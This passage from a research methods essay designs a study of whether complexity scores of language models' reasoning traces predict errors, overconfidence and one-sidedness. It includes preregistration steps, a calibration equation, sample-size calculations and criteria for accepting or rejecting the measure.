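A convincing test would need to measure complexity properly, then find out whether it adds anything. It could run as follows.

1. **Register the predictions.** Before collecting any data, the researchers state which direction they expect for each kind of question, how they will combine paragraph scores, and how large a gain would matter. For example, they might predict that dialectical complexity goes with less overconfidence and elaborative complexity with more.

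2. **Choose three kinds of question.** Problems with answer keys allow a clean test of error. Forecasting questions, on events after the models' training data ends, are closest to the human evidence. Contested questions test for one-sidedness. The problems should be new and hard enough that each model gets a fair number wrong.

3. **Collect full traces from several current models.** Outside researchers would need open-weight models for this. Each model answers each question several times and states its confidence after each answer.

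4. **Have experts score the traces.** Two qualified coders score each trace without knowing the model or whether the answer was right, and with the final answer removed, as in the REMOVE test. They score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately. A third person checks a sample against the manual, because coders can agree and both be wrong. The two raters in Sadi and colleagues' study agreed closely on correctness, yet both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers had to change 247 labels.

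5. **Measure the competitors.** These include trace length, a count of hedges, stated confidence, agreement between two samples, the topic, and the difficulty of the question.

6. **Analyse error, overconfidence and one-sidedness separately.** People other than the complexity coders rate one-sidedness, so that one person's impression of a text doesn't determine both scores.

7. **Test the fitted equations on new questions and new models.** The researchers leave out whole model families when fitting, then apply the equations to them without changes.

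8. **Repeat the test with a prompt to sound balanced.** The same models answer the same questions with this added instruction, and the coders don't know which traces came from which version. The researchers again apply the original equations.

Difficulty is the hardest of these to control for. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of models, other than the one being tested, that get a question wrong. Across all eight of the paper's models, this share correlated with human-derived difficulty at only .35 on one set of mathematics problems and .54 on another. An imperfect control leaves some difficulty unaccounted for, which could make a style score look useful when it isn't.

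Comparing several attempts by one model at the same question removes that problem, but it still wouldn't show that complexity causes right answers. As *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* notes, an attempt that already has a productive approach may both be worded differently and reach the right answer. For forecasts, researchers could compare each Brier score with that of the same day's consensus forecast, as Karvetski and colleagues did.

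To test for overconfidence, the researchers could fit this equation, where log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p:

log-odds of being right = a + b × complexity + c × log-odds of stated confidence

If b is zero, complexity doesn't help predict overconfidence. With a = −0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.7, answers given with 90% confidence would be right 79% of the time when the trace's complexity score is 1, and 87% of the time when it is 3. A user could trust the second group's stated confidence more. Confidence of 100% has no finite log-odds, so the researchers would have to cap it, perhaps at 99%.

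### How many traces the study needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10 at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent cases they need is approximately:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

A correlation of .10 would be a reasonable lower limit, because anything weaker would rarely be worth using. If a tenth of the answers are wrong, this correlation corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59, and a threshold that flags 10% of correct answers would catch only 17 of 100 errors. Detecting a correlation of .10 with 80% power in a two-sided test at the .05 level takes about 780 answers.

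Scoring errors increase the sample size needed to detect the correlation. If expert scores correlate at .10 with correctness, and a cheaper scorer's mistakes are unrelated to correctness, the cheaper scores' correlation with correctness is .10 multiplied by their correlation with the expert scores.

| Scorer's correlation with expert scores | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 780 |
| .85 (minimum for a human coder) | 1,080 |
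| .70 (trained model, English comments) | 1,600 |
| .46 (AutoIC) | 3,700 |

Expert coding needs the fewest traces but much more labour. If 1,080 traces have 40 paragraphs each and a coder spends two minutes on a paragraph, one coder would need 1,440 hours. To reduce the labour, experts could score a few hundred traces to check a language model's scores, and the model could then score the rest.

The cases also have to be independent, and 780 attempts at ten questions would not be independent. A common correction multiplies the number of traces by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of traces per question and ρ measures how alike traces from the same question are. With five traces per question and ρ = .3, the study needs about 1,720 traces from 343 questions. Forecasting questions can also depend on each other, because one election can settle dozens of them. These totals are for a single estimate,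 so researchers who want a reliable result for each model and each kind of question would need about that many cases for each result.

### What would count for and against the measure

The most persuasive evidence for the measure would be that it helps reviewers find more errors from a model that was not used to fit the equation. Suppose a team has time to check 140 answers, and choosing them by length, hedging, stated confidence and two-sample agreement catches 50 of 100 errors. If adding complexity scores raised that to 56, and the improvement held across several unseen models, the scores would be worth using. The case would be stronger still if expert scores predicted errors better than a simple count of words such as "however", since that would suggest that the signal comes from the structure of the reasoning rather than its vocabulary.

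The evidence against the measure would be strong if the improvement disappeared once the equation included difficulty, if complexity predicted errors in one model and correct answers in another, or if the measure failed the retest. If a prompt to sound balanced raised complexity scores but not accuracy, complexity would be safe to use only where prompts don't ask for balance. If both rose, the effect would be harmless and might suggest a better prompt.

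A correlation near zero would count against the measure only if the study were large enough. With 100 independent traces, a correlation of zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −.20 to .20, so the measure could still carry a useful signal in either direction. With 1,600 traces, the interval narrows to about −.05 to .05, and researchers could reasonably stop testing the measure.

The answer could also differ by kind of question. If complexity added nothing on mathematics but identified overconfident forecasts or one-sided policy answers, developers could use it only for forecasts and policy questions. If it helped only on mathematics, the result would be harder to interpret, because the score might be detecting failed attempts rather than complexity.
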